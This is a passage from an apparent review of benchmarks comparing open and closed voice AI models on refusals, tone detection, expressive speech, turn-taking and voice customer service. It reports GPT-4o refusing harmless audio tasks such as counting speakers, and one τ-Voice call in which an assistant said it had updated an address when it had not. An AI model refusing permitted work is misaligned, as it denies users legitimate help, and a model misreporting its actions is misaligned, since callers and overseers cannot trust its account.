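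In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4o on a benchmark of 180 audio tasks and recorded its refusals. It declined to identify speakers, estimate their age or judge whether a recording was fake. It also refused some harmless tasks, such as counting the speakers. When asked whether two recordings came from the same person, it refused much more often on some datasets than on others, perhaps because the wording or sound quality differed. But it did about as well as Qwen2-Audio on emotion recognition, so it evidently answered many of those questions.

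Lin and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to decline when it would otherwise have to make something up, so some refusals may have nothing to do with privacy. A refusal of this kind would indicate that the task is too hard for the model.

In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding in Southeast Asian languages, GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the questions about recognising a speaker and answered the rest correctly, so its low score on this task is very misleading. It might still have got some of the refused questions wrong, since it may have answered only the easier ones.

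Refusals probably don't explain all of GPT-4o-Audio's poor result on MMSU, however. Wang and colleagues examined 300 of its wrong answers and classed 14.7% as refusals, compared with 3.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and none for Kimi-Audio or Qwen2.5-Omni. GPT-4o-Audio got about 2,180 of the 5,000 questions wrong, which implies around 320 refusals. Suppose that every one of them came from the 1,345 questions about tone and speaker traits, of which it got about 304 right. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer would be

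$$\frac{304}{1345 - 320} \approx 30\%.$$

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got about 42% of the full set right. GPT-4o-Audio would score well below that even under the assumption most favourable to it.

### Noticing tone and acting on it

Testing whether the voice changes a model's answer requires keeping the words the same. *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,137 short utterances whose words give no hint of the speaker's state. Most come in three spoken versions, one with a chosen vocal cue, one with a different cue and one neutral. The cues include sobbing, whispering, coughing and background sounds such as rain.

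Each model answered multiple-choice questions about the cue and about what it implied, then replied to the utterance as it would in conversation. GPT-4o graded the text of each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it took the voice into account. For three models, Zhou and colleagues repeated the conversation test, this time telling the model what the cue was.

| Model | Naming the cue | Reasoning from it | Reply takes voice into account | The same, with cue supplied |
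|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 66.3% | 68.0% | 3.42 | 4.45 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 56.7% | 63.0% | 3.36 | – |
| Step-Audio (130B) | 40.7% | 45.9% | 3.09 | 4.19 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 25.5% | 22.3% | 2.93 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.9% | 57.7% | 2.92 | 3.68 |

GPT-4o-Audio came first in all four columns, unlike on MMSU. Its lead over the best open model was small for naming, where a version of Audio Flamingo 3 scored 65.2%, and for the reply, where DeSTA2.5-Audio nearly matched it. GPT-4o-Audio may also have had an advantage, because another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini-TTS, produced many of the emotional voices. When human raters graded a sample of the replies on the same scale, GPT-4o-Audio averaged 4.27, Step-Audio 4.17 and Qwen2.5-Omni 3.81.

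The last column helps separate noticing a cue from responding to it. All three models gave much better replies once they knew the cue, so they can respond to a sad or exhausted speaker but mostly fail to detect the emotion or exhaustion themselves. Step-Audio improved the most and was also the worst of the three at naming cues. Qwen2.5-Omni improved the least and ended further behind the other two than before. These results are consistent with larger backbones making better use of a cue without being better at detecting it, but a comparison of three models with different designs can't establish that.

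The reply scores probably exaggerate how much models notice about a speaker's voice without being asked. Zhou and colleagues reported each model's results using the instructions that suited it best. Seven models took the voice into account most when the instructions told them to, but an ordinary user wouldn't give that instruction. Most of the voices were also synthetic. When two voice actors recorded 491 of the scripts, the three leading models did worse, especially in their replies.

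GLM-4-Voice took the speaker's voice into account in its replies about as well as Qwen2.5-Omni did, but it was far worse at naming vocal cues. Zhou and colleagues suspect that GLM-4-Voice has trouble following multiple-choice instructions. If so, a model that scores low on naming emotions can still be somewhat sensitive to tone, as can a model that refuses to answer.

### Conversations of several turns

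Tone and background sound can also matter over a longer exchange, for instance when a patient sounds more anxious with each answer. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 multi-turn conversations. Native English speakers recorded the user's side, with acted emotion in the paralinguistic part and added sounds, such as alarms, in the ambient part. Human raters checked each spoken reply against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the percentage met. In the table, Doubao is ByteDance's voice assistant, and the "GPT-4o as judge" column gives GPT-4o Realtime's ratings of the same systems.

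| System | Weights | Paralinguistic, human raters | Paralinguistic, GPT-4o as judge | Ambient sound, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Closed | 78.8 | 66.3 | 60.1 |
| Doubao | Closed | 77.1 | 73.6 | 60.4 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Open | 75.5 | 74.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | Closed | 73.8 | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Step-Audio-Chat (130B) | Open | 70.2 | 67.8 | 59.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | Open | 50.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
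| Moshi | Open | 46.6 | 47.2 | 29.6 |
| Human replies | – | 61.5 | 66.7 | 63.6 |

The human raters scored the best closed system 3 points above the best open one on paralinguistic conversations and 5 points above it on ambient sound. Each system received only about 50 human assessments per category, and Du and colleagues warn that small differences aren't reliable. The paralinguistic score also combines understanding the user's tone with speaking expressively, so it doesn't measure either ability separately.

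Parameter count doesn't explain the ranking. GLM-4-Voice, with 9 billion parameters, scored higher than Step-Audio-Chat, with 130 billion, on both tone and ambient sound. Step-Audio-Chat scored 13 points higher on conversations that depended only on the words. Du and colleagues think it helps that Step-Audio-Chat turns earlier parts of the conversation into text, which leaves it less audio to keep track of. Doing so presumably also loses how the user sounded in those earlier turns.

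The human replies scored lower than those of several models, which is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of human-like sensitivity. In a separate test, raters choosing between two replies picked the longer one 57% of the time, so a brief, natural answer may have been at a disadvantage.

The judge models' ratings of tone often differed from those of the human raters. For example, GPT-4o scored Kimi-Audio 25 points higher than the human raters did, which put it almost level with the top systems even though the humans had ranked it near the bottom. For non-verbal cues such as background sounds, the correlation between the judge models' ratings and human ratings was close to zero when the models worked from audio, but often above 0.85 when they worked from transcripts with written notes such as "[laughs]".

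The judges, GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, were all closed systems, and they could grade tone reliably only when someone had written the cues down. If leading closed systems in 2025 had understood tone much better than open models, they should have been able to grade it from a recording.

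## Whether expressive and emotional speech depends on scale

An assistant that detects a user's exhaustion still has to reply in a suitable voice. "You should get some rest" can sound caring or bossy, depending on pitch, pace and loudness. A developer could make the caring tone more reliable by making the model larger, training it on more audio, or improving the later training that shapes its delivery.

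Most of the evidence on which of these matters comes from text-to-speech (TTS) models, which read text aloud. They do much the same job as the output half of a speech-to-speech model, and some developers have compared several sizes of the same TTS design.

### How expressive detail gets lost

Suppose one person says "Really?" with rising pitch, in surprise, and another says it flatly, in boredom. Semantic tokens mainly encode the words, so they may represent both recordings with the same codes. A backbone that works only with those codes can't learn the difference, however many parameters it has. When the model generates speech, the codes don't specify the pitch, so the decoder will probably produce an ordinary one. Acoustic tokens preserve the difference, but they also use many bits to encode the speaker's voice and the sound of the room.

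*BASE TTS* (Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon model with tokens between these extremes. The tokenizer puts the speaker's voice into a separate vector and is trained to keep information about the speaker out of the codes, so that they can represent the words and the prosody. It produces 50 codes a second from a table of 256, or $50 \times \log_2 256 = 400$ bits a second. The decoder then adds the speaker's voice back.

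Inworld, a company that sells speech synthesis, chose the opposite design for its model TTS-1. Its codes, drawn from a table of 65,536, describe the words and the voice together at 800 bits a second. This seems to have made emotion harder to control at first. According to the *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), the team put tags such as "[sad]" in front of the training texts, but the tags had no effect on the finished model. Inworld suspects that the model couldn't separate the style of a recording from the speaker's voice. The team solved this by joining a neutral recording to an emotional one from the same speaker, so that the style changed while the voice stayed the same.

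More audio may partly make up for imperfect tokens. Łajszczak and colleagues had listeners rate the naturalness of speech made with their new tokens and with more conventional ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Listeners rated the two equally natural in English, which made up about 90% of the training audio. In Spanish, which made up about 2%, the new tokens scored 74.7 and the conventional ones 73.3. The team hypothesizes that good tokens matter more when audio is scarce. But the 1.4-point difference is small, and the test didn't measure emotion.

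The training recordings can also lack expressiveness. A model that learns from a synthesiser's neutral readings will tend to sound neutral, and more hours of the same readings won't help. Open assistants are particularly likely to have this problem because their developers often use synthetic speech in place of real conversations with an assistant. Filtering real speech may also remove expressive recordings. Inworld discarded the fastest and slowest 5% of its fine-tuning recordings in each language because they often contained errors, but some of them may have been excited or hesitant speech.

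In a cascade, the synthesiser receives only the text of the reply. Words like "I'm so sorry" suggest a tone, but "Okay, let's go through it again" should sound different to a frustrated learner than to a cheerful one, and the text doesn't show which learner is listening. A larger synthesiser would still lack that information. A short written instruction, such as "speak gently", would help much more, provided that an earlier part of the system had detected the frustration.

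### BASE TTS and the claim of emergence

Łajszczak and colleagues argue that expressive abilities emerge in speech models, much as other abilities do in text models. They trained three versions of BASE TTS and wrote 20 test sentences for each of seven difficulties, including emotions, questions and foreign words. One sentence describes a man whispering so as not to wake a baby, and the model should read it in a whisper. An expert linguist scored each reading from 1 to 3. For emotions, 1 meant no audible emotion, 2 meant some but not enough, and 3 meant the emotion was right. Ordinary listeners also rated the naturalness of two voices from 0 to 100.

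| Version | Parameters | Audio hours | Naturalness, male voice | Naturalness, female voice | Linguist's average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150M | 1,000 | 61.5 | 68.1 | Below 1.25 for emotions, paralinguistic sounds and foreign words |
| Medium | 400M | 10,000 | 70.5 | 72.0 | At least 1.75 in every category |
| Large | 980M | 100,000 | 72.2 | 72.3 | About 2 for emotions and paralinguistic sounds |

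The parameter counts leave out the decoder, which adds about 150 million.

The claim of emergence is based on the medium model conveying emotion to some extent when the small one essentially couldn't. But the medium model had 2.7 times as many parameters and was trained on ten times as much audio, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Three models are also too few to distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement that levels off. The linguist's scale may have exaggerated the jump, since a reading with a faint trace of sadness could still have scored 1.

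The next step, which used another tenfold increase in audio and a model 2.5 times as large, brought a much smaller gain of 1.7 points for the male voice and 0.3 for the female one, and the second difference wasn't statistically significant. Emotional delivery was still rated only about "present but insufficient".

Even if the jump is real, it happened at a small scale by current standards. The open model Moshi is about 18 times the size of the medium BASE TTS and was trained on 700 times as much audio, so a threshold this low can't separate open models from closed ones. There could be a higher threshold, but the shrinking gains from medium to large are not evidence of one.

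### TTS-1 and TTS-1-Max

Inworld's TTS-1, with 1.6 billion parameters, and TTS-1-Max, with 8.8 billion, allow a clearer test of the effect of size. They share an audio tokenizer and a training recipe, with about 1 million hours of audio for pre-training and 200,000 hours of transcribed speech for fine-tuning. But they are built on Llama models of different sizes, so the larger one also starts with better text abilities.

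After fine-tuning, Inworld used reinforcement learning. The model reads each text aloud eight times, and training favours the readings that score above the group's average. The score combines how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes the reading, how closely the voice matches the target speaker, and another network's prediction of the sound quality. The table gives the percentage of words the recogniser got wrong on English texts.

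| Model | Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTS-1 | 1.6B | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| TTS-1-Max | 8.8B | 6.9 | 5.1 |

The larger model's error rate was 1.0 to 1.2 points lower than the small model's, while reinforcement learning lowered the error rate by 1.6 to 1.8 points. The small model with reinforcement learning was therefore clearer than the large one without it. These errors measure clarity, though, and clear speech isn't necessarily expressive.

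Listeners' preferences are more relevant here, and they showed little difference between the two models. In blind comparisons, people chose TTS-1-Max over TTS-1 in 26 of 47 votes. Tossing a coin 47 times would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Against three commercial systems, from ElevenLabs, Cartesia and OpenAI, TTS-1 won 58% of its votes and TTS-1-Max won 60%. With only about 20 listeners, all recruited by Inworld, these comparisons could easily have missed a modest advantage for the larger model, though probably not a very large one.

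These votes were about overall preference, and listeners entered their own text. Inworld also used listener votes to choose the versions that responded best to emotion tags, but it published no scores for emotional delivery by model size, so it is still an open question whether the larger model sounds sadder when it should.

### VocalBench

*VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests complete voice assistants and scores the sound of the reply separately from its text. It has 9,400 items, and the results cover 15 systems. It measures naturalness with UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. It measures clarity by transcribing the spoken reply and comparing the transcript with the text the model produced, so mumbled or missing sentences count as errors.

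Another 500 items test emotional replies. The user sounds neutral, angry, happy, sad or surprised, and a judge model scores the text of the reply. The sound of the reply gets a separate score:

$$S_A = \sum_{i \in E} p_i s_i$$

Here $E$ is the set of emotions, $p_i$ is the probability that an emotion classifier gives to emotion $i$ in the reply, and $s_i$ is a rating of how well that emotion suits the user's situation. Suppose the user is sad, and the ratings are 5 for a sad voice, 3 for a neutral one and 0 for a happy one. If the classifier gives probabilities of 70% for sad, 20% for neutral and 10% for happy, the reply scores $0.7 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 4.1$. The emotion column below shows the sum of the scores for text and sound.

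| System | Size | Knowledge (%) | Naturalness | Clarity errors (%) | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 0.5B | 2.2 | 4.44 | 19.6 | 5.43 |
| VocalNet-1B | 1B | 43.0 | 4.44 | 5.1 | 6.75 |
| VocalNet-8B | 8B | 68.0 | 4.45 | 4.7 | 7.12 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 9B | 56.4 | 3.87 | 11.6 | 6.90 |
| Kimi-Audio | 7B | 62.2 | 2.36 | 38.0 | 6.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7B | 69.5 | 4.17 | 1.2 | 6.39 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo (closed) | – | 65.0 | 4.41 | 1.7 | 6.23 |
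| Cascade with GPT-4o (closed) | – | 86.2 | 4.47 | 5.0 | 6.77 |

Naturalness hardly depends on size. Mini-Omni, with half a billion parameters, answers almost no knowledge questions correctly, yet its voice scores about as well as the best in the table. The two VocalNet models differ by 25 points in knowledge and by only 0.01 in naturalness. The larger one scores higher on emotion, but better wording could explain this, since the emotion score includes the text.

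Sounding natural and sounding suitably emotional also seem to be different abilities. Kimi-Audio had the lowest naturalness score of all 15 systems but the best score for the emotion in its voice. This may be partly due to UTMOS, a network that predicts general ratings and could give unusual but fitting delivery a low score.

Neither closed entry scored highest on emotion. The cascade came close to the best open models even though its synthesiser never received the user's voice. The users in this test describe emotional experiences, so GPT-4o could often work out a suitable reply from the words. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether an assistant can adapt its delivery to tone alone. Its only closed speech-to-speech system is Alibaba's Qwen-Omni-Turbo, and it leaves out the audio versions of GPT-4o and Gemini.

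Liu and colleagues checked their text judge against three people. When the judge scored two replies differently, each person agreed with it about which was better at least 88% of the time. This check didn't cover the emotion classifier. They also used the classifier to select most of the emotional recordings for the test, so its errors could affect both the choice of recordings and the scores. If it detects mainly obvious, acted emotion, it may label a quietly sympathetic voice as neutral.

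### EmergentTTS-Eval and systems from 2026

*EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger case that closed systems are more expressive. It expands the BASE TTS sentences into 1,645 harder ones. In the emotion category, a character's feelings build over a long passage of dialogue and then switch to a contrasting emotion.

Listening to one system read the whole set takes about seven hours, so Manku and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It receives the text, instructions on what to listen for and two recordings in random order, one of them from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts. A system's win rate is

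$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}},$$

so 50% means that it is level with GPT-4o-mini-tts.

GPT-4o-Audio came first, with 65.2% overall and 88.8% on emotions. Orpheus-TTS, a speech synthesiser, did best among the seven open models, closely followed by Qwen2.5-Omni. All seven were very bad at pronouncing text such as web addresses and formulas.

Newer systems have caught up on this test. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the synthesiser Fish Audio S2, reportedly an open model, 81.9% overall and 86.6% on emotions, with the same judge and opponent. But Fish Audio first had Gemini 3 Pro, a strong closed text model, rewrite the test sentences to help guide S2's delivery. The score is therefore good evidence that S2 can follow detailed instructions, but weaker evidence that it could produce a fitting delivery without them. In Xiaomi's tests, MiMo-Audio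 also beat GPT-4o-mini-tts at following written descriptions of a speaking style.

Whether an audio model can judge expressive speech is debatable. Manku and colleagues report that Gemini's preferences correlate highly with people's and that other judge models give similar results. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at naming emotions in neutral sentences, and in MTalk-Bench the judge models' assessments of tone often differed from people's. The task Manku and colleagues set is probably easier, because the text can indicate how it should be spoken. If it includes "he whispered", Gemini only has to decide which of two recordings has the better whisper.

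Predicted naturalness is a poor substitute for comparing recordings directly. In tests by Manku and colleagues, Deepgram's Aura-2 had the highest predicted naturalness, but several systems with lower scores had higher win rates when Gemini compared the recordings. The synthesiser Bark scored higher on naturalness than some open models but did much worse than them in Gemini's comparisons.

Unlike the test by Zhou and colleagues, these TTS tests don't require the system to respond to a user's voice. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four closed systems from 2026 on speech in which the words and the delivery both carry meaning: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. They summarise their conclusion in the paper's title, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*.

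### Voices, recordings and post-training

Closed systems may owe much of their expressiveness to factors other than scale. OpenAI worked with voice actors to create the preset voices for GPT-4o. An actor can sound tender, amused or alarmed in the same voice, whereas a podcast host may never sound alarmed. Companies with popular voice products can also collect data on which replies people prefer and train on it.

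Manku and colleagues found that the win rate could change noticeably when the same model used a different voice, and GPT-4o-Audio's top score is for a voice called Ballad. Instructions also matter. GPT-4o-mini-tts reached a 56% win rate against its own default readings when the prompt asked for a suitable delivery, such as an emotionally expressive one. It was also the only system to pass 50% on difficult pronunciations, ahead of GPT-4o-Audio, which is presumably larger. Manku and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini-tts specifically for this.

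Inworld's emotion tags are the best example of what a small set of well-chosen recordings can do. Adding tags to individual recordings had failed, but the tags worked once Inworld used paired recordings. These came to 180 hours from 340 speakers, less than 0.02% of the pre-training audio. All of them were in English, but the tags also had some effect in other languages, which Inworld calls an emergent capability. That effect probably also depended on the multilingual speech in the model's earlier training.

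Preparing ordinary recordings more carefully may also help. Łajszczak and colleagues replaced about half of their automatic transcripts with the original text, found online. This quadrupled the number of quotation marks, where readers often change voice. They report fewer glitches at unusual punctuation, but any effect on expressiveness is a guess.

The evidence for preference training is weaker. Inworld's reinforcement learning rewarded clarity, similarity to the target voice and sound quality, but not emotion. It might have favoured plain delivery, because speech recognisers usually transcribe calm speech more accurately than sobbing speech. Inworld says a reward for emotion could be added, but doesn't report trying one.

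Expressive speech still depends partly on scale. BASE TTS learned a degree of emotional delivery from public recordings, mostly made outside studios, without emotion labels. The version trained on 1,000 hours couldn't do this, so a model apparently needs either a reasonable amount of varied speech or enough parameters to learn from it, and perhaps both. A larger text backbone could also help a model recognise that a line is bitter or affectionate when the text doesn't say so, although a written instruction can supply much the same information.

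To separate these causes, researchers would need to train models of one design, varying size, hours of ordinary speech and hours of acted speech independently, and have listeners rate only emotional lines. Inworld has published its training code under the permissive MIT licence, so an outside team would mainly need the recordings and the computing time. One pre-training run took about ten days on 32 H100 processors for TTS-1-Max and about two days for TTS-1.

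## Whether robustness and turn-taking in live conversation depend on scale

Researchers can test tone and expressive speech one reply at a time, but on a live call an assistant also has to keep deciding whether to speak. For example, a customer might say "My order number is... hang on", look for a piece of paper while a dog barks, then read out six digits in a strong accent. The assistant has to wait through the pause, ignore the dog, get the digits right and change the correct order. If closed systems have a clear lead anywhere, it could well be in live calls, because a mistake at any step can ruin the call.

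At least one small open model is already good at timing its turns. But the best-known test of live conversation as a whole has no scores for open full-duplex models.

### What Full Duplex Bench measures

Full Duplex Bench plays recorded or synthetic user speech to a model and checks when the model talks. The first version has 727 clips, according to *DiffuPlex* (2026), a paper on faster full-duplex models. The user pauses mid-turn in 353 of them, finishes a turn in 119 and interrupts in 200. The other 55 test backchannels, short acknowledgements such as "mm-hmm". The main measure is how often the model takes the turn, which it should do rarely during a pause and almost always once the user has finished.

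Version 1.5 adds 498 clips in which the model is speaking when the user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, or when there are other voices in the background.

Artificial Analysis uses four categories from the two versions. A model passes a pause clip by staying silent, a turn-taking clip by replying, an interruption clip by addressing what the user said, and a backchannel clip by continuing to talk.

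*From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to French, predicts that handling pauses will depend little on the language, since the model mainly has to detect silence. It predicts that handling interruptions will depend on the language the most, because the model has to understand the new request. By the same reasoning, a larger backbone may help more with interruptions than with pauses.

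### Timing and reasoning in open models

The table shows the combined Full Duplex Bench score next to the score for spoken reasoning puzzles, both from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 26 November 2026.

| Model | Weights | Full Duplex Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Open | 91.0% | 19.1% |
| Raon SpeechChat | Unclear | 86.2% | 57.5% |
| FLM-Audio | Open | 62.0% | 16.0% |
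| Moshi | Open | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Freeze-Omni | Open | 58.7% | 33.4% |
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | Open | 52.9% | 27.0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | Closed | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | Closed | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | Closed | 74.3% | 96.6% |

A model can evidently be good at timing and bad at reasoning, or the reverse. PersonaPlex is 4 points behind GPT-Live-1 on timing but 71 points behind on reasoning. It is 17 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on timing, although Gemini solves nearly all the reasoning puzzles. Among the smaller entries, Raon SpeechChat, from the South Korean games company Krafton, has the best balance of the two abilities, but it counts as evidence about open models only if Krafton has published its weights.

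The other open models do worse than their scores suggest. If the four categories counted equally, a model that spoke at every silence and never stopped for the user would score about 50%, because it would pass the turn-taking and backchannel clips and fail the rest, including the pause clips. Four of the open models score between 53% and 62%.

The benchmark may also be too easy to show how far ahead the closed systems are. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* a 30-point improvement over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. But Artificial Analysis scores GPT-Realtime-2.1 between 92.7% and 95.7%, depending on the reasoning setting, which leaves no room for a 30-point gain. OpenAI must have used different clips or stricter scoring. It also mentions large gains in turn-taking speed, which a simple pass rate could miss. PersonaPlex might be much further behind on OpenAI's version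 of the test.

### Moshi and PersonaPlex

PersonaPlex and Moshi allow a better test of whether timing depends on scale, because they share a design and have about 7 billion parameters each. Nvidia started from Moshi's weights and trained PersonaPlex for six hours on eight A100 processors, using 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation, mostly customer service (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026, *PersonaPlex*). For the version it released, Nvidia added 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations and changed how it made the synthetic ones.

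| Model | Speaks in synthetic pauses | Speaks in recorded pauses | Replies when the user finishes | Delay before replying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| PersonaPlex, experimental | 58.4% | 66.2% | 99.2% | 0.07 s |
| PersonaPlex, released | 35.8% | 43.1% | 90.8% | 0.17 s |
| Gemini Live | 25.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |

Moshi talks over nearly every pause, while the released PersonaPlex talks over about 40% of them. PersonaPlex is no larger than Moshi, and its new training audio amounts to less than 0.1% of the 7 million hours used to train Moshi. Training on real conversations is a plausible reason for the improvement between the two PersonaPlex versions, but the change in synthetic speech could also have contributed.

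Gemini Live handles pauses better than either version of PersonaPlex, but it fails to reply a third of the time and takes more than a second when it does reply. Part of the difference between the two systems therefore comes from how readily each is set to reply. A developer can reduce false starts by making a model wait longer, but this slows its replies.

These results don't match the 91.0% that Artificial Analysis reports for PersonaPlex. With equal weights, the released version's results on pauses and turn-taking would limit its average to about 88%, even with full marks for interruptions and backchannels. Artificial Analysis must have used different clips, settings or weights.

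Roy and colleagues also trained their model on fractions of their data. GPT-4o rated replies to interruptions at 4.44 out of 5 for the model trained on a quarter of the data, 4.21 for the model trained on all of it, and 0.77 for Moshi. The score for staying in a customer-service role rose with more data, from 4.20 to 4.48. Most of the gain over Moshi came from the first few hundred hours of data.

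A model with a stronger backbone doesn't necessarily handle pauses better. *D2* (2026) presents a method for making turn-based models full-duplex and applies it to Qwen3-Omni. The converted model replied at least 99% of the time when the user finished or interrupted, and GPT-4o rated its answers after interruptions at 4.6 to 4.7. But it stayed silent in only 19–26% of synthetic pauses, compared with 64% for the released PersonaPlex. This fits the expectation that a good backbone helps with interruptions more than pauses. The two models also differ in training, so the backbone may not be the reason for the poor result on pauses.

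Even a model that can't answer questions may be good at timing. *TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems, including prompted full-duplex models and simple rule-based detectors. The strongest was voice activity projection, a method that predicts from the audio who will speak in the next few moments. It detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 0.37 seconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 0.99 seconds. Full-duplex models may have been at a disadvantage because they don't output explicit decisions about whose turn it is. Still, a developer whose large model has poor timing could add a specialised detector instead of training a larger model.

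### Nvidia's listening test

Nvidia also asked people how natural PersonaPlex sounded in conversation. Raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, listened to samples from five models and scored them from 1 to 5. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals. The first column uses interruption clips from Full Duplex Bench, and the second uses Nvidia's own customer-service questions.

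| Model | Interruptions | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 3.90 ± 0.15 | 3.59 ± 0.12 |
| Gemini Live | 3.72 ± 0.14 | 3.22 ± 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.70 ± 0.13 | 2.37 ± 0.20 |
| Freeze-Omni | 3.51 ± 0.18 | 2.38 ± 0.21 |
| Moshi | 3.11 ± 0.15 | 2.83 ± 0.13 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that PersonaPlex is, to their knowledge, the first open model with naturalness comparable to closed commercial systems. "Comparable" is fair, but the first column doesn't show that PersonaPlex is better. Its lead over Gemini is 0.18, and if the ratings are independent, the margin of error on that difference is

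$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.14^2} \approx 0.21.$$

The customer-service lead of 0.37 is statistically convincing. However, Nvidia designed those questions and trained PersonaPlex mostly on customer-service conversations, although with different scenarios. When GPT-4o graded the content of the customer-service replies, Gemini came first, with 4.73 to PersonaPlex's 4.48.

These scores are for the experimental model. In a separate test with other raters, the downloadable version scored 2.95 and Gemini scored 2.80, each with a margin of error of about 0.25, so that lead could easily be chance.

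The raters heard short recordings and didn't talk to the models, so they may not have minded problems that would annoy a caller. Qwen2.5-Omni took 2.7 seconds to respond to interruptions, more than twice as long as Gemini, yet scored almost the same. Google has since released newer voice models. On Full Duplex Bench, Artificial Analysis gives a Gemini preview from September 2025 30.3% and Gemini 3.8 Live 96.1%.

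### Customer service by voice

τ-Voice tests whether an assistant can manage a conversation and finish a job at the same time. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, adapted 278 written customer-service tasks about shopping, flights and phone contracts. GPT-4.1 plays the caller and a synthesiser speaks its lines. The assistant has to follow company policy and use software tools to look up and change records. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state and it has told the caller what the task requires.

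Every assistant receives telephone-quality audio. In the clean condition, the callers have American accents, speak from a quiet place and don't interrupt. The realistic condition adds a range of accents, background noise, lost fragments of audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people.

In one simulated call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, Gemini Live stops talking when the caller cuts in with "Jigsaw first", but then says nothing for five seconds. Later the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and Gemini breaks off to reply "Sure, take your time." It correctly keeps talking when the caller says "mm-hmm".

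In the written version, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54%. In the clean condition, the voice assistants from xAI, OpenAI and Google completed 51%, 49% and 31%. In the realistic condition, they completed 38%, 35% and 26%. Most of their shortfall from GPT-5 was therefore already present with clean audio.

Ray and colleagues then added one difficulty at a time to the shopping tasks. The table gives the percentage completed.

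| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| Noise and poor connection | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| Varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by only 1, while interruptions lowered Google's by 11 and apparently didn't lower xAI's. All three companies can afford very large models, so scale alone evidently doesn't make an assistant robust. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because a score from one run of 114 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The accents were also synthetic, and Ray and colleagues treat the accent findings as only indicative.

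The three systems also had different faults in conversation. OpenAI's responded whenever it should have, but it also responded to 94% of the coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people that it should have ignored. Google's ignored about half of these but failed to respond in about 30% of the cases where it should have. xAI's interrupted callers 84 times for every 100 turns they took.

Two people examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text models, or voice assistants given clean audio, could usually do. The simulated caller caused 14 of the failures. Among the assistants' errors, 29 were mistakes of logic and 26 were mistakes in transcription, so better reasoning would prevent some failures and better hearing would prevent others. The most common obstacle was checking the caller's identity, because the assistants misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. In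 one call, the assistant said it had updated an address when it had not.

Ray and colleagues tested only closed systems. Evidence on how open models handle difficult audio comes from simpler tests. On variants of *VoiceBench*, for example, Chen and colleagues found their cascade slightly more robust to noise. Peng, Chao and colleagues (2025) report in *FD-Bench* that all the full-duplex models they tested had trouble with frequent interruptions and noise, and sometimes failed to respond at all. In *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, GPT-4o-Audio scored higher on robustness than the open models, but Gemini Live didn't.

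### Large differences among closed systems

Artificial Analysis runs τ-Voice on newer systems. The table sets its results beside the same systems' Full Duplex Bench scores.

| System | τ-Voice | Full Duplex Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime Mini (October 2025) | 15.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 30.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini, high reasoning | 29.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high reasoning | 45.7% | 95.7% |
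| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low reasoning | 59.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium reasoning | 74.5% | 94.9% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 97.0% |
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% | – |
| Phonic 1.1 | 82.8% | – |

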